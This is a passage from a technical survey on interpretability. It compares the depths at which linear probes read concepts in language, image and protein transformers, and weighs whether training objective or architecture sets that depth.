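StrategyQA in Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, shows a full rise and fall:

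| Depth | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 51.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% | 73.3% | 67.5% | 60.4% |

At the first layer, the probe barely beats guessing yes or no. Its accuracy rises over the next layers and peaks at 73.3% at 67% depth. If onset is the first sampled depth where accuracy reaches 95% of its peak, or 69.6%, then onset is also at 67% depth. A 90% threshold requires 66.0%, and accuracy at 50% depth is 0.2 points below that. The test set has about 458 questions, so sampling error alone is around 2 points, and we can't really tell from these data whether the 90% onset is at 50% or 67% depth.

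The decline is much larger than that error. By the last layer the probe has lost 13 points and does slightly worse than it did a quarter of the way through the network.

The wording of the prompts may explain why. Each StrategyQA prompt ends with "Let us think step by step", so the next token should begin an explanation, and the last layer doesn't immediately need the answer to predict it. The film-review prompts instead call for a verdict, and in the same model sentiment accuracy stays between 92 and 94% from the middle layer to the last. Both results fit the training-objective view.

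The coin puzzles fit this explanation less well. Their prompts end by asking for "Yes or No", yet probe accuracy in Gemma-7B drops from 88% at 67% depth to 57% at the last layer. The explanation could still hold if Gemma-7B doesn't use the information when it answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that was questioned directly, solved only 51% of the coin puzzles. If Gemma-7B also answers roughly at random, its next token doesn't depend on the correct answer, so that answer needn't remain readable at the last layer.

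### Whether "complex" was defined independently

Jin and colleagues label tasks as complex partly from the probe results, so their separate measure of difficulty is an important check on those labels. In one version of the study, that measure is the accuracy of a single chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It supports two of the three "complex" labels, because the model scored lowest on the coin puzzles (51%) and Counterfact (53%). It doesn't support the third, StrategyQA, because the model scored higher on it (70%) than on common knowledge (56%), which counts as easy.

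The common-knowledge task shouldn't count as an early success. Its accuracy is almost flat across layers, which Jin and colleagues take to mean that models already understand the task in their shallow layers. In Gemma-7B, accuracy goes from 73.7% at the first layer to 75.9% at the last. But the first-layer F1 score, which combines how many of the positive cases a probe finds with how often its positive answers are right, is only 0.05. The probe is putting almost every claim in the negative class, and it gets 74% right because about 74% of the claims are negative. The first-layer F1 was about 0.2 or lower in eight of the nine models.

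The AUC is a better guide. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In Gemma-7B, the AUC for common knowledge rises from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.75 at half depth and then stays there. By this measure, common knowledge becomes readable at about the same depth as Counterfact.

Other studies found that concepts become readable in a different order. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that truthfulness was strongest in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, while sentiment and toxicity consolidated later. But in Gemma-7B, probes for film sentiment were close to their best by 25% depth, while probes for Counterfact did not reach that point until 50%. A concept can also become harder to read before it becomes easier. In Gemma-2-2B, probe scores for reasoning fell below their starting level between layers 6 and 14 and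 recovered at layer 15.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested probes on an abstract property, the level of thinking a question demands under Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from recalling facts to creating something new. The probes became accurate in early layers and stayed accurate in later ones. This may be another abstract label with simple clues, since a question's verbs may often indicate its level. How early a probe succeeds may depend more on how directly the wording indicates a concept than on how abstract the concept is.

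### The best layer for general use

Skean and colleagues looked for the layer whose activations are most useful across many tasks, whereas a probe for sarcasm tests one concept. They used 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), including classifying messages by intent, grouping articles by subject and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

In nearly every task, some earlier layer scored higher than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16% across models, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. Choosing the best of a dozen or more layers after seeing the scores always produces some gain, so a 2% gain may mean little. Selection alone can't easily explain a 16% gain, especially when the score is an average over many tasks.

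The pattern held in BERT, in Pythia, an ordinary autoregressive transformer, and in Mamba, which also predicts the next token but carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Skean and colleagues measured how much each model compresses a text by the entropy of its token vectors:

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. If all the tokens in a text vary along a single direction, S is 0. If they vary equally along four, S is log 4, or about 1.39.

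The entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M but stayed high throughout BERT. Mamba-370M had a flatter curve than Pythia, with less compression in the middle layers. Mamba and Pythia are both trained to predict the next token, so that objective alone can't determine how strongly a model compresses its input.

Pythia models learn the dip. It deepened during training, while the earliest layers settled quickly and then changed little. The dip was also deeper in larger Pythia models, at least up to 1 billion parameters.

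### The peak in intrinsic dimension

The average score on 32 tasks shows which layer is most useful, but not what changes in the layers leading up to it. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for a change in the geometry of the activations.

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is how many independent numbers it takes to describe a point's position among its neighbours. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it takes three coordinates to locate a point on it in a room. Researchers can estimate it from distances. In d dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows roughly as r^d, so

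distance to neighbour 2k ÷ distance to neighbour k ≈ 2^(1/d)

If the ratio is 2, the points lie along a line. If it is 1.07, they fill about ten dimensions.

Cheng and colleagues ran 20-token extracts through five models with about 7 billion parameters each and recorded the last token's activations. Every model had 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token, but the intrinsic dimension of these activations was only in the tens. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. An untrained model had no peak, and shuffling the words made the peak much smaller, so it seems to reflect the processing of meaningful text.

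Probes began to work well during this peak. The researchers trained small non-linear probes to detect swapped words, words that don't fit the meaning of a sentence, and clauses in the wrong order. Their accuracy generally reached or approached its maximum within the peak. Linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity levelled off there too. Over the same layers, probes became worse at recovering the length of the text and the words in it.

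OPT is the most informative of the five models. Its peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23, and its probes also reached their best scores later than the other models' probes did. OPT goes through the same sequence as the others but starts at about 53% depth instead of 20%, even though it has the same number of layers, a similar size and the same objective. This supports the idea that the models share an order and is strong evidence against the idea that they share a relative depth, though five models are a small sample.

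An earlier peak was also associated with better next-token prediction. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the model's average next-token surprisal was 0.65. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models that finish analysing the text sooner have more layers left to refine their predictions. The 15 data points come from only five models, and three of the points are from OPT.

The two findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Skean and colleagues, who found compression in the middle layers, looked at how much the tokens within one text differ from each other. Cheng and colleagues, who found a peak in dimension there, looked at how the final tokens of many texts differ. A layer could make the tokens of each text more alike while spreading different texts over more dimensions.

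The studies also differ on what happens after accuracy peaks. In most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, it stayed nearly constant through the final layers. Grammar and plausibility help to predict the next word, so it is useful for them to stay readable in the later layers. The answer to a StrategyQA question is less useful for predicting the next word when that word only begins an explanation.

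### Words that fade and return

If layers gradually replaced words with meanings, each word's identity should be easiest to read at the start and become steadily harder. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. At each layer, they trained a linear map to recover a token's input vector from its activations.

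The token was easy to identify in the earliest layers, hardest around mid-depth, and then easier again before accuracy fell near the end. Cheng and colleagues had seen a similar recovery when they used probes to identify which words a text contained. They suggest that concrete words matter again as the model prepares its output.

The middle layers lost word identity without capturing meaning any better. Rizwan and colleagues tested every layer on MTEB tasks and found that scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose, fell at about 40 to 60% depth, and then recovered. Scores for reranking search results stayed flat, and those for clustering rose unevenly. The best layer was usually among the last few, though often not the last one.

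This conflicts with the finding that the best layer is near the middle. Both studies used MTEB, so the conflict must come from the models or the details of the procedure. Skean and colleagues' detailed comparisons mostly cover models with less than half a billion parameters, while Rizwan and colleagues used newer models with up to 12 billion. Nobody has yet run both sets of models through the same procedure. Compression can't fully explain the sag, because the sag also appeared in a version of Gemma 3 that lets every token attend to the whole text, and entropy hardly changed with depth in that model.

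Rizwan and colleagues also tested directly whether a layer puts meaning above wording. They took a sentence a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor d that shares most of a's words but means something else. A layer passes if

distance(a, p) < the smaller of distance(a, d) and distance(p, d)

Failures to separate paraphrases from distractors occurred at every depth and were common around the middle. Only later layers were more reliable. Instruction-tuned models matched their untuned versions up to about mid-depth and did better after that. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but did much worse when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as which of two things acts on the other.

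Grammar and meaning may also coexist at every layer. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that syntax and semantics occupy separable parts of the activations at all depths in Pythia-410M. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), however, finds signs that grammar comes before meaning in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, with grammatical and meaningful tokens geometrically separated in early layers and hints of meaning emerging late. Both findings can hold if every layer contains both kinds of information and only their influence on the overall geometry changes. A study of the dominant pattern will then find an order, while one that searches for each kind of information separately may find both throughout.

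### Where recent studies put the peak

Studies of more specific concepts often place the peak in the middle or later layers, but the exact layer is less informative than it seems. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers and found peaks between 40 and 90% depth. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layers on three natural-language datasets were 14, 15 and 17. On a synthetic dataset, the best layer was 28, but only because several late layers tied at a perfect score, so the onset would have been more informative than the peak.

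*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a mathematical problem has a solution. The probes were most accurate at layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and layer 18 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. In later layers, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly, declining much less steeply than it did for StrategyQA.

A concept can be readable long before it shows up in the model's predictions. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) examined what 18 models encode about the cultures that myths come from. It used linear probes and the logit lens, which applies the model's final vocabulary scoring to an earlier layer to see what token it would predict there. The depth at which the probes performed best varied by model family. The depth at which correct answers began to appear as the logit lens's top prediction was far more uniform, at 88 to 97%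 of the way through every model.

### Henry's zones and the separation curve

Henry, an independent researcher, ran the most direct test of whether each concept has one peak and whether concepts keep their order. The results below come from the second version of the study (August 2026), which retracts several claims from the first.

The Concept Allocation Zone framework starts with 250 pairs of contrasting texts per concept, for example a credible statement and one that isn't. At each layer l, it computes the separation

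S(l) = ‖m_A − m_B‖ ÷ √(½(v_A + v_B))

where m_A and m_B are the average activations of the two groups, and v_A and v_B are their total variances. If the averages are 3 apart and each variance is 4, the separation is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

The separation is quick to compute and needs no trained probe, but it can miss a readable concept because its denominator includes variation in every direction, including those unrelated to the concept. Two groups could be perfectly distinguishable along one low-variance direction and still have a low separation because the activations vary a lot in other directions.

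The separation curve plots S(l) against depth, and the low points between its peaks mark the borders of the zones. Each zone gets a score that rises with the prominence of its peak, its width, and the share of all variation that lies along one direction.

Henry applied this to seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from eight families. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Many of the curves had more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, sentiment had its main peak at 42% depth, while temporal order had peaks at 17% and 50%. In OPT-2.7B, causation had peaks at 3%, 12% and 72%.

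For concepts with both a shallow and a deep peak, the direction separating the two groups at one peak had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.41 with the direction at the other, depending on the concept. Random directions would have a similarity of about 0.02, and identical ones 1. Neither direction resembled the vectors of individual words associated with the concept. Henry had expected the shallow one to resemble them, which would have meant that early layers respond to vocabulary and later ones to meaning. It remains unclear whether the two directions are separate representations or a single one that rotates gradually.

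The depth at which a concept peaks can change a lot when the texts change. In GPT-2-XL, credibility peaked at 60% depth in the first version and at 94% after Henry rebuilt the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the pairs for these seven concepts, so the curves partly reflect how one model portrays credibility or causation. In a check on four models with pairs written by 14 models, the broad categories of concept kept their order, but individual peaks moved by a median of about 9 percentage points.

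### Whether concepts keep their order

To test the prediction that concepts keep their order, Henry used Kendall's τ, which compares the order in one model with the average order across models:

τ = (pairs of concepts in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The first version reported a median τ of 0.47, with positive values in all 26 models. The second reports a median of 0.05, with positive values in only 17 of 29 models. Seven concepts make 21 pairs, so a τ of 0.05 is equivalent to 11 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. The result was far from statistically significant, and the verdict is "not supported".

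That result depends on how the procedure chooses a location for a concept with several peaks. The main analysis uses the zone with the highest overall score. Using the tallest peak instead raises the median τ to 0.43, which corresponds to 15 pairs in the same order and 6 in the opposite order. In OPT-2.7B, for example, the highest-scoring zone for causation is at 12% depth, so the main analysis counts it as an early concept. If the peak at 72% were the tallest, the tallest-peak rule would count it as a late one.

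A companion analysis by Henry applied the tallest-peak rule to 17 concepts in 28 models. The median τ was 0.40, meaning that about 70% of concept pairs were in the expected order in a typical model, and no model had a negative value. Average depths ranged from 21% for specificity to 81% for exfiltration (taking data out of a system without permission). This is reasonable evidence for a loose order, but it isn't enough to predict where a particular concept will be found in a new model.

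### Whether the peak is the best place for ablation

Henry also predicted that the best place to remove a concept would be the middle of its zone. To remove a concept at one layer, the procedure deletes the part of the activations that lies along the concept's direction v, which has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The best layer is the one where this weakens the concept most for the least disruption to unrelated text.

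The prediction failed. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, removing a concept worked about equally well at any layer after it had formed, and did the least damage in late layers, so the best place to remove it was after the zone. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more. Henry attributes the difference to how redundantly the models encode concepts, but the first group also has older designs, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The companion analysis, which covers 17 concepts, rates the prediction as partially supported because the general region mattered, even though the exact peak didn't.

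These tests are less independent than they appear because the method locates a concept by the distance between two averages, then removes the direction that separates them. This collapses the separation at that layer whether or not the model uses the concept there, so only the effect that remains at the final layer is informative. A small pilot avoided the problem by measuring changes in the model's next-token predictions. Removing the concept at the layer where the separation peaked had no more effect than removing it at comparable layers.

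## Whether the training objective or the architecture sets the depth

Most language models share one basic design and one objective, so comparing them can't show whether the architecture or the objective determines where concepts are clearest. Vision transformers are more useful here because researchers have trained similar stacks of layers on images with very different training objectives. If the architecture sets the depth, concepts should be clearest at similar depths in all of these networks, but if the objective sets it, that depth should change with the objective.

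The training objective can be hard to separate from the architecture. For example, predicting the next piece of an image is an objective that nearly always occurs together with causal attention. Causal attention is part of the architecture and lets each position receive information only from earlier ones.

### Five image transformers with different objectives

Skean and colleagues extended their study of language models to five image transformers, and probed every layer of each for the ImageNet categories:

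- ViT learned to output the labels of labelled photographs.
- BEiT learned to fill in hidden patches, each represented by a token from a fixed vocabulary.
- MAE also learned to fill in hidden patches, but as pixels.
- DINOv2 learned to give altered copies of the same image similar representations.
- AIM learned to predict each patch from the patches before it, row by row.

In the first four models, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In AIM it peaked at intermediate layers, where the entropy of the patch vectors also dipped, as it does in the language model Pythia. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes the mid-depth peak, whether the data are text or images.

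One autoregressive image model is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since AIM differs from the others in more than its objective. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes AIM models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion web images plus ImageNet, while DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images.

AIM is also not strictly autoregressive. In training, a random number of patches at the start of each image can attend to one another in both directions, and the model predicts only the rest. For their recognition tests, El-Nouby and colleagues removed the causal restriction, so every patch could attend to every other, as in BEiT. The best layer still came before the last one. AIM's peak must therefore come from what the model learned in training, not from causal attention during the test.

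### How much accuracy AIM loses

The original AIM results also show how small the decline is. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Model | Layers | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-0.6B | 24 | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| AIM-1B | 24 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| AIM-3B | 24 | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| AIM-7B | 32 | 82.4% | 84.0% |

The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through each model, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points after it, compared with 13 points for StrategyQA probes in Gemma-7B. AIM's categories are still easy to read at the last layer, so AIM differs from the other four image models, but only modestly.

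The last layer's disadvantage also depends on the concept. El-Nouby and colleagues compared layer 20 of AIM-7B with the last layer on 15 sets of images, and layer 20 did better on 12 of them. Its largest advantage was 8.1 points, on infographics. It did slightly worse on satellite photographs and on one set of tissue images, and 1.7 points worse on a set of cell images. Perhaps these three sets depend more on fine texture, which a model that predicts pixels has to retain through its last layer.

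El-Nouby and colleagues suggest that AIM's best layer comes early because its training objective is generative, and generating an image is a different task from classifying one. This explanation is broader than one based on autoregression, since it could also apply to BEiT and MAE, which learn by generating missing parts of images.

### Where other autoregressive image models peak

Image GPT is an older model that treats an image as a sequence of pixels, each in one of 512 colours, and predicts every pixel from the earlier ones. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found where it represents image categories without training a probe. They ran 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet categories through the model. At each layer, they calculated the share of each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours that had the same label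 as the photograph. A photograph scores 0.3 if 9 of its 30 neighbours have its label.

In all three sizes of image GPT, the average score peaked at around 40% depth. The peak was 0.15 in the smallest model, 0.27 in the middle one and 0.35 in the largest, compared with about 0.003 for neighbours chosen at random. The peak was also sharper in the larger models.

Two other models show nearly the same pattern. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-Quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN*, trained VIM, which represents an image as 1,024 tokens and predicts them in order. Linear probes on VIM improved quickly over the first layers, peaked in the middle and got worse in the last few. They chose layer 15 of 36 in the larger version, where the probe scored 73.2%, and layer 10 of 24 in the smaller one, where it scored 65.1%. The network that produces the tokens is normally trained partly with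 a classifier that evaluates its pictures, but they left the classifier out for these tests to keep label information out of the model.

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) returned to predicting raw pixels, using 32×32-pixel images and a more modern transformer. In their largest experiment with published layer-by-layer results, the best probe scored 39.75% at layer 16 of 36, or 44% depth. They trained models of many shapes, with 6 to 72 layers, and describe the best layers as generally "middle-to-late", so the 44% figure does not hold for every model of this kind.

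AIM seems to peak much later than these models partly because of how we count layers. During training, AIM has 12 more blocks after its last transformer layer. These form a prediction head that turns each patch's vector into predicted pixels, and researchers discard it before using the model for recognition. If we include the head, layer 20 of AIM-7B is 45% of the way through (20 of 44). In the 24-layer versions, layer 16 moves from two-thirds of the way through to 44% (16 of 36).

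All four models would then peak at 40 to 45% depth. This could be a coincidence, and the blocks in the head are simpler than full transformer layers because they have no attention. But relative depth can depend a lot on what we count as the end of the network.

### A protein model that also loses concepts

Valeriani and colleagues also studied ESM-2, a family of protein transformers trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein chain from those on both sides. ESM-2 isn't autoregressive, so if autoregression were the only cause of the decline, its concepts should still be present in the final layers.

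The concept in this experiment was remote homology. Two proteins are remote homologs if they have a common ancestor and a similar structure but very different amino acid sequences. For each of 10,256 proteins, the researchers counted how many of its 10 nearest neighbours were remote homologs, leaving out close relatives.

At the input, the neighbours carried no information about remote homology. The score then rose to about 0.8 and stayed there for more than half of the network. At the last layer it fell suddenly to about 0.4, so a typical protein went from eight related neighbours to four. This loss is far bigger than AIM's, even though this model doesn't predict anything in sequence.

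BERT, which fills in masked words, also does better at its middle layers than at its last one, and in diffusion models such as SiT, categories become harder to read near the output. The decline therefore doesn't require autoregression.

### What the change in dimension adds

Valeriani and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations. In both families it peaked in the early layers, at about 32 in the largest model of each. It then fell to between 5 and 7 in ESM-2, and to about 22 in image GPT, at 40% depth. Labels and homology were clearest where the dimension was low. By the last layer, the dimension had returned to roughly its value at the input.

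Valeriani and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. In their view, image GPT has no separate encoder and decoder, but training has made its first layers work like an encoder and its last layers like a decoder. Yu and colleagues interpret VIM in the same way.

Earlier research found dimensions of 13 to 24 at the end of convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and image GPT's low point of 22 is within this range. So the middle of a generator may resemble the end of a classifier, as the training-objective view would predict. But activations with the same dimension can represent quite different things, and Valeriani and colleagues leave a direct comparison to future work.

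The architecture alone can't produce this pattern, because the dimension was nearly the same at every layer before training. During training, the early peak appeared first and the low stretch developed later. Image GPT and ESM-2 have similar architectures and both learn to reproduce their data, so comparing them can't show which similarity matters more. ViT is more informative because it is also a transformer but outputs labels, and its accuracy doesn't decline.

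Low dimension isn't a reliable guide to the best layer in every model. In the language models that Cheng and colleagues studied, probes approached their best scores during the peak in dimension, not after it. Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and sentiment was clearest at the low point between the first two.

### When the last layer isn't the end of the network

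MAE trains an encoder, which processes the visible patches, and a separate decoder, which uses the encoder's output to draw the hidden ones. Researchers then discard the decoder, so the "last layer" in Skean and colleagues' comparison is an interior layer of the network that was trained. Accuracy rises up to that layer even though MAE learns to produce pixels. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that generating data makes concepts fade, because they may well fade in the decoder, which the comparison doesn't cover.

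An experiment on AIM supports this argument. El-Nouby and colleagues trained versions of the smallest model with different prediction heads and probed the features that remained after removing the head:

| Head used in training | Accuracy of linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 64.0% |
| 6 blocks | 65.3% |
| 8 blocks | 68.1% |
| 12 blocks | 70.0% |

With the same training objective, categories became easier to read from the probed features when more blocks separated those features from the predicted pixels. El-Nouby and colleagues suggest that the head handles the low-level work of predicting pixels, so the main network can represent more abstract features. But a longer head also makes the whole network larger, which could improve the features for other reasons.

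The discarded decoder can't be the whole explanation, because AIM also has a discarded head and still peaks before its last remaining layer. AIM may differ from MAE because its head processes each patch separately, so the main network must gather all the information the prediction needs from other patches. MAE's decoder can move information between patches, so its encoder can leave more of that work to the decoder.

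If this were the reason, giving AIM a head with attention should help a lot. El-Nouby and colleagues tried a full transformer as the head, and the linear probe improved only from 70.0% to 70.5%. They didn't report whether the best layer moved, so the explanation is still possible, but this result gives it little support.

Discarding the final layers is also common in models that don't generate images. Networks that learn to recognize altered copies of an image often have a small head that is discarded after training. The head keeps the main network from specializing in those alterations. El-Nouby and colleagues cite DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, as one example. Florian Bordes and colleagues (2023), cited by Skean and colleagues, showed that removing certain layers from self-supervised encoders can improve accuracy on other tasks.

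The comparison of five image models therefore provides much less evidence that autoregression makes concepts fade than it seemed to. ViT outputs the labels that the probes test for, so its accuracy should rise to the end on almost any account. MAE's last layer isn't the end of the trained network, and DINOv2 doesn't have to reproduce images. Only BEiT's result clearly supports autoregression over the broader explanation that generating data makes concepts fade.

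### Whether reproducing the data is a better explanation

The table shows what each model learned to output and where its concepts were clearest. The concepts are image categories except in BERT, where they are a range of language tasks, and ESM-2, where they are remote homologs.

| Model | Output in training | Autoregressive? | Where concepts are clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labels | No | Last layer |
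| DINOv2 | Matching representations | No | Last layer |
| MAE | Hidden pixels | No | Last layer before the decoder |
| BEiT | Hidden image tokens | No | Last layer |
| BERT | Hidden words | No | Before the last layer |
| ESM-2 | Hidden amino acids | No | Long plateau before the last layers |
| SiT | Image with its noise removed | No | 71% |
| AIM | Next patch | Yes | About 67% |
| Image GPT | Next pixel | Yes | About 40% |
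| VIM | Next image token | Yes | About 42% |
| Yan and colleagues' model | Next pixel | Yes | 44% |

Having to reproduce the data explains more of the table than autoregression does. BERT, ESM-2 and SiT are not autoregressive, yet they lose their concepts before the end. The need to reproduce the data would explain all three, as well as MAE if concepts fade in its decoder, but not BEiT. Autoregression may still affect how early the peak comes, since all three models with peaks below 50% are autoregressive.

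In El-Nouby and colleagues' tests, BEiT scored 62.2% on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for a larger MAE. They used the average of the last six layers, so BEiT may have scored low because its best layers came earlier, or because it had learned less about categories at every layer. Skean and colleagues found no earlier peak, which counts against the first explanation. Because so much depends on BEiT, an independent set of probes on every layer would be useful.

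Perception Encoder, which Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is an exception among models that don't reproduce their data. It learned to match images with text, and its best features for several tasks were in intermediate layers, not at the output. Matching a caption requires a summary of the picture, which may leave out details that other tasks need, such as exactly where each object is.

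A broader rule, that a concept fades in the last layers when the output doesn't need it, would also cover this case. It is close to the original training-objective view, and it fits the sentiment probes that stayed accurate to the end of Gemma-7B when the model was prompted for a verdict. But the broader rule is harder to test, because almost any decline can be explained afterwards by saying that the output didn't need the concept. Researchers would have to specify in advance which concepts each output needs.

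### Moving the peak without changing the architecture

Another way to separate the two explanations is to keep the architecture fixed and change the training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *iFSQ*, did something close to this with LlamaGen, an autoregressive image generator. They began by asking what each layer of the ordinary model represents, using two measures:

similarity to current token = average of cos(hₗ(i), h₀(i))

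similarity to next token = average of cos(hₗ(i), h₀(i + 1))

Here hₗ(i) is the vector at layer l for position i, and h₀ is the input vector. For example, if position 5 holds a patch of sky and position 6 the edge of a roof, the second measure shows whether the vector at position 5 has started to resemble the roof's vector.

LlamaGen's representations became less similar to the current token with depth, while their similarity to the next token rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers. Lin and colleagues describe this as a switch from encoding the current token to predicting the next one. Over the same layers, the representations also became more similar to those of DINOv2, which are good for recognizing objects.

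In LlamaGen, object-related information seems to increase as the model forms its prediction. This is a problem for the simple account in which a generator forms concepts first and then replaces them with detail. The increase makes some sense, because it is hard to predict the next part of a roof without recognizing a house. The correlation between similarity to the next token and similarity to DINOv2 ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 across versions of the model. But any two quantities that rise with depth will be correlated, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

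Lin and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewarded similarity between a chosen layer and DINOv2, as in the earlier alignment experiment on SiT. They trained separate copies of the model with layer 1, 4, 8 or 12 aligned. In each copy, similarity to DINOv2 peaked at the aligned layer. All the copies had the same architecture, so the architecture can't have determined where the similarity peaked.

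The researchers rewarded the same property that they later measured, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. It shows that the architecture allows the peak to occur at different depths, but not that ordinary objectives, such as predicting the next token or filling in hidden patches, would put it at different depths.

The choice of layer also affected image quality. In a 24-layer LlamaGen, aligning layer 8 reduced FID from 20.14 to 17.17, while aligning layer 20 reduced it only to 19.85. In larger models, the best layer was also about a third of the way through, at layer 12 of 36 and layer 16 of 48. According to Lin and colleagues, aligning deeper layers works less well because the vectors there are starting to represent the next patch, so they are a poor match for DINOv2's representation of the current one.

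However, they found the same best depth of about one-third in diffusion transformers, which don't predict a next token, so a switch to next-token prediction can't be the general reason. A more likely reason is that both kinds of generator need many layers after the aligned one to produce detail. One-third is the best depth for adding this reward, but concepts may peak at a different depth in an ordinary model. In SiT, the two depths were far apart.

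In a related result for language models, Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions that other researchers had converted to bidirectional attention and then trained further. The token vectors of the version further trained only on unlabelled text had higher entropy than the original model's, while those of the version that also had supervised training had lower entropy than the original's. Both versions use the same kind of attention, so the difference comes from training. This is evidence about compression, not about the depth of any particular concept.

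### An experiment that would separate the explanations

El-Nouby and colleagues came close to a fair comparison of objectives. They trained one AIM model to predict the next patch and others to fill in hidden patches, and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The next-patch (autoregressive) model scored 78.2% on ImageNet, while the others scored 77.8% with three-quarters of the patches hidden and 70.3% with half hidden. The autoregressive model did slightly better at the final layers, where we might expect it to do worse if autoregression alone pushed categories away from them. The researchers didn't publish these results layer by layer, so it could still have had a higher peak at an earlier layer.

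A decisive experiment would probe every layer. Researchers would train copies of one transformer on the same images, with the last layer connected directly to the output so that no decoder or head could hide a decline. One copy would output labels, another the next patch, another the hidden patches and another the image with its noise removed. A fifth would fill in hidden patches using causal attention, which would separate the effect of the attention from the effect of the objective. The explanations predict different results:

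| If the depth depends on | Concepts should be clearest |
|---|---|
| The architecture in general | At the same depth in every copy with the same attention |
| Causal attention | Earlier in the two copies with causal attention |
| Autoregression | Earlier only in the copy that predicts the next patch |
| Reproducing the data | Before the last layer in every copy except the one that outputs labels |

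The probes should cover colours, textures and objects that aren't among the labels, because the copy that outputs labels would do well on those labels at the last layer simply from being trained to output them. Each copy would also need several training runs with different random starting weights, since a difference of a few layers between two single runs could be due to chance.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with 12 extra blocks before the output. If concepts fade because the final layers have to produce detail, the extra blocks should take over some of that work, and the peak should move towards the end of the original layers. In some copies, accuracy might keep rising through the last of the original layers, as it does in MAE.

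Some of the necessary models already exist. *GIVT* (Tschannen, Eastwood and Mentzer, 2023) describes two versions of an image generator that work on the same kind of compressed images. One predicts the next vector using causal attention, and the other fills in masked vectors using attention in both directions. Comparing their layers would be a useful start, although any difference could come from either the attention or the objective.

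Mahner and colleagues compared the penultimate layers of 25 copies of one convolutional network that had learned different tasks from the same images. Probing the other layers, including those of any decoder used in training, would be another test that takes little work.

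## How the choice of probe and readout moves the answer

The kind of probe and the readout can both change the depth at which a concept seems clearest, so some apparent differences between classifiers, image generators and language models may come from how concepts are measured.

### Averaging every token or reading one

In the broadest test of this, Batra and colleagues probed every layer of 25 text models on 13 datasets. The tasks were classifying single texts, judging how two sentences relate, rating how similar two sentences are, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each combination of model, dataset, readout and probe gave one curve of scores by layer, for a total of 617 curves.

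The experiments used four readouts. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens, and the last-token readout keeps only the final one. The third readout uses the vector of CLS (short for "classification"), a special token that BERT and similar models put at the start of every text. CLS stands for no word, and its vector serves as a summary of the text. The fourth readout combines the average vectors of two sentences.

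| Readout | Curves | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| CLS token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Sentence pair | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

The CLS vector starts out the same for every text, so a probe can't learn anything from it until attention has brought in information from the words. But the average of the word vectors contains something about every word from the start, and a word like "dreadful" may be enough to classify a film review.

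The percentages for mean pooling and CLS aren't directly comparable, because Batra and colleagues used mean pooling only for classification, which may peak early whatever the readout. But the readout also makes a difference within classification. There, the CLS and last-token readouts peaked in the last third in 96 of 143 curves (67%), and each of those curves has a mean-pooled partner with the same model, dataset and probe. In one group of sentence-similarity models, the median peak was at 8% depth with mean pooling and 83% with the last token.

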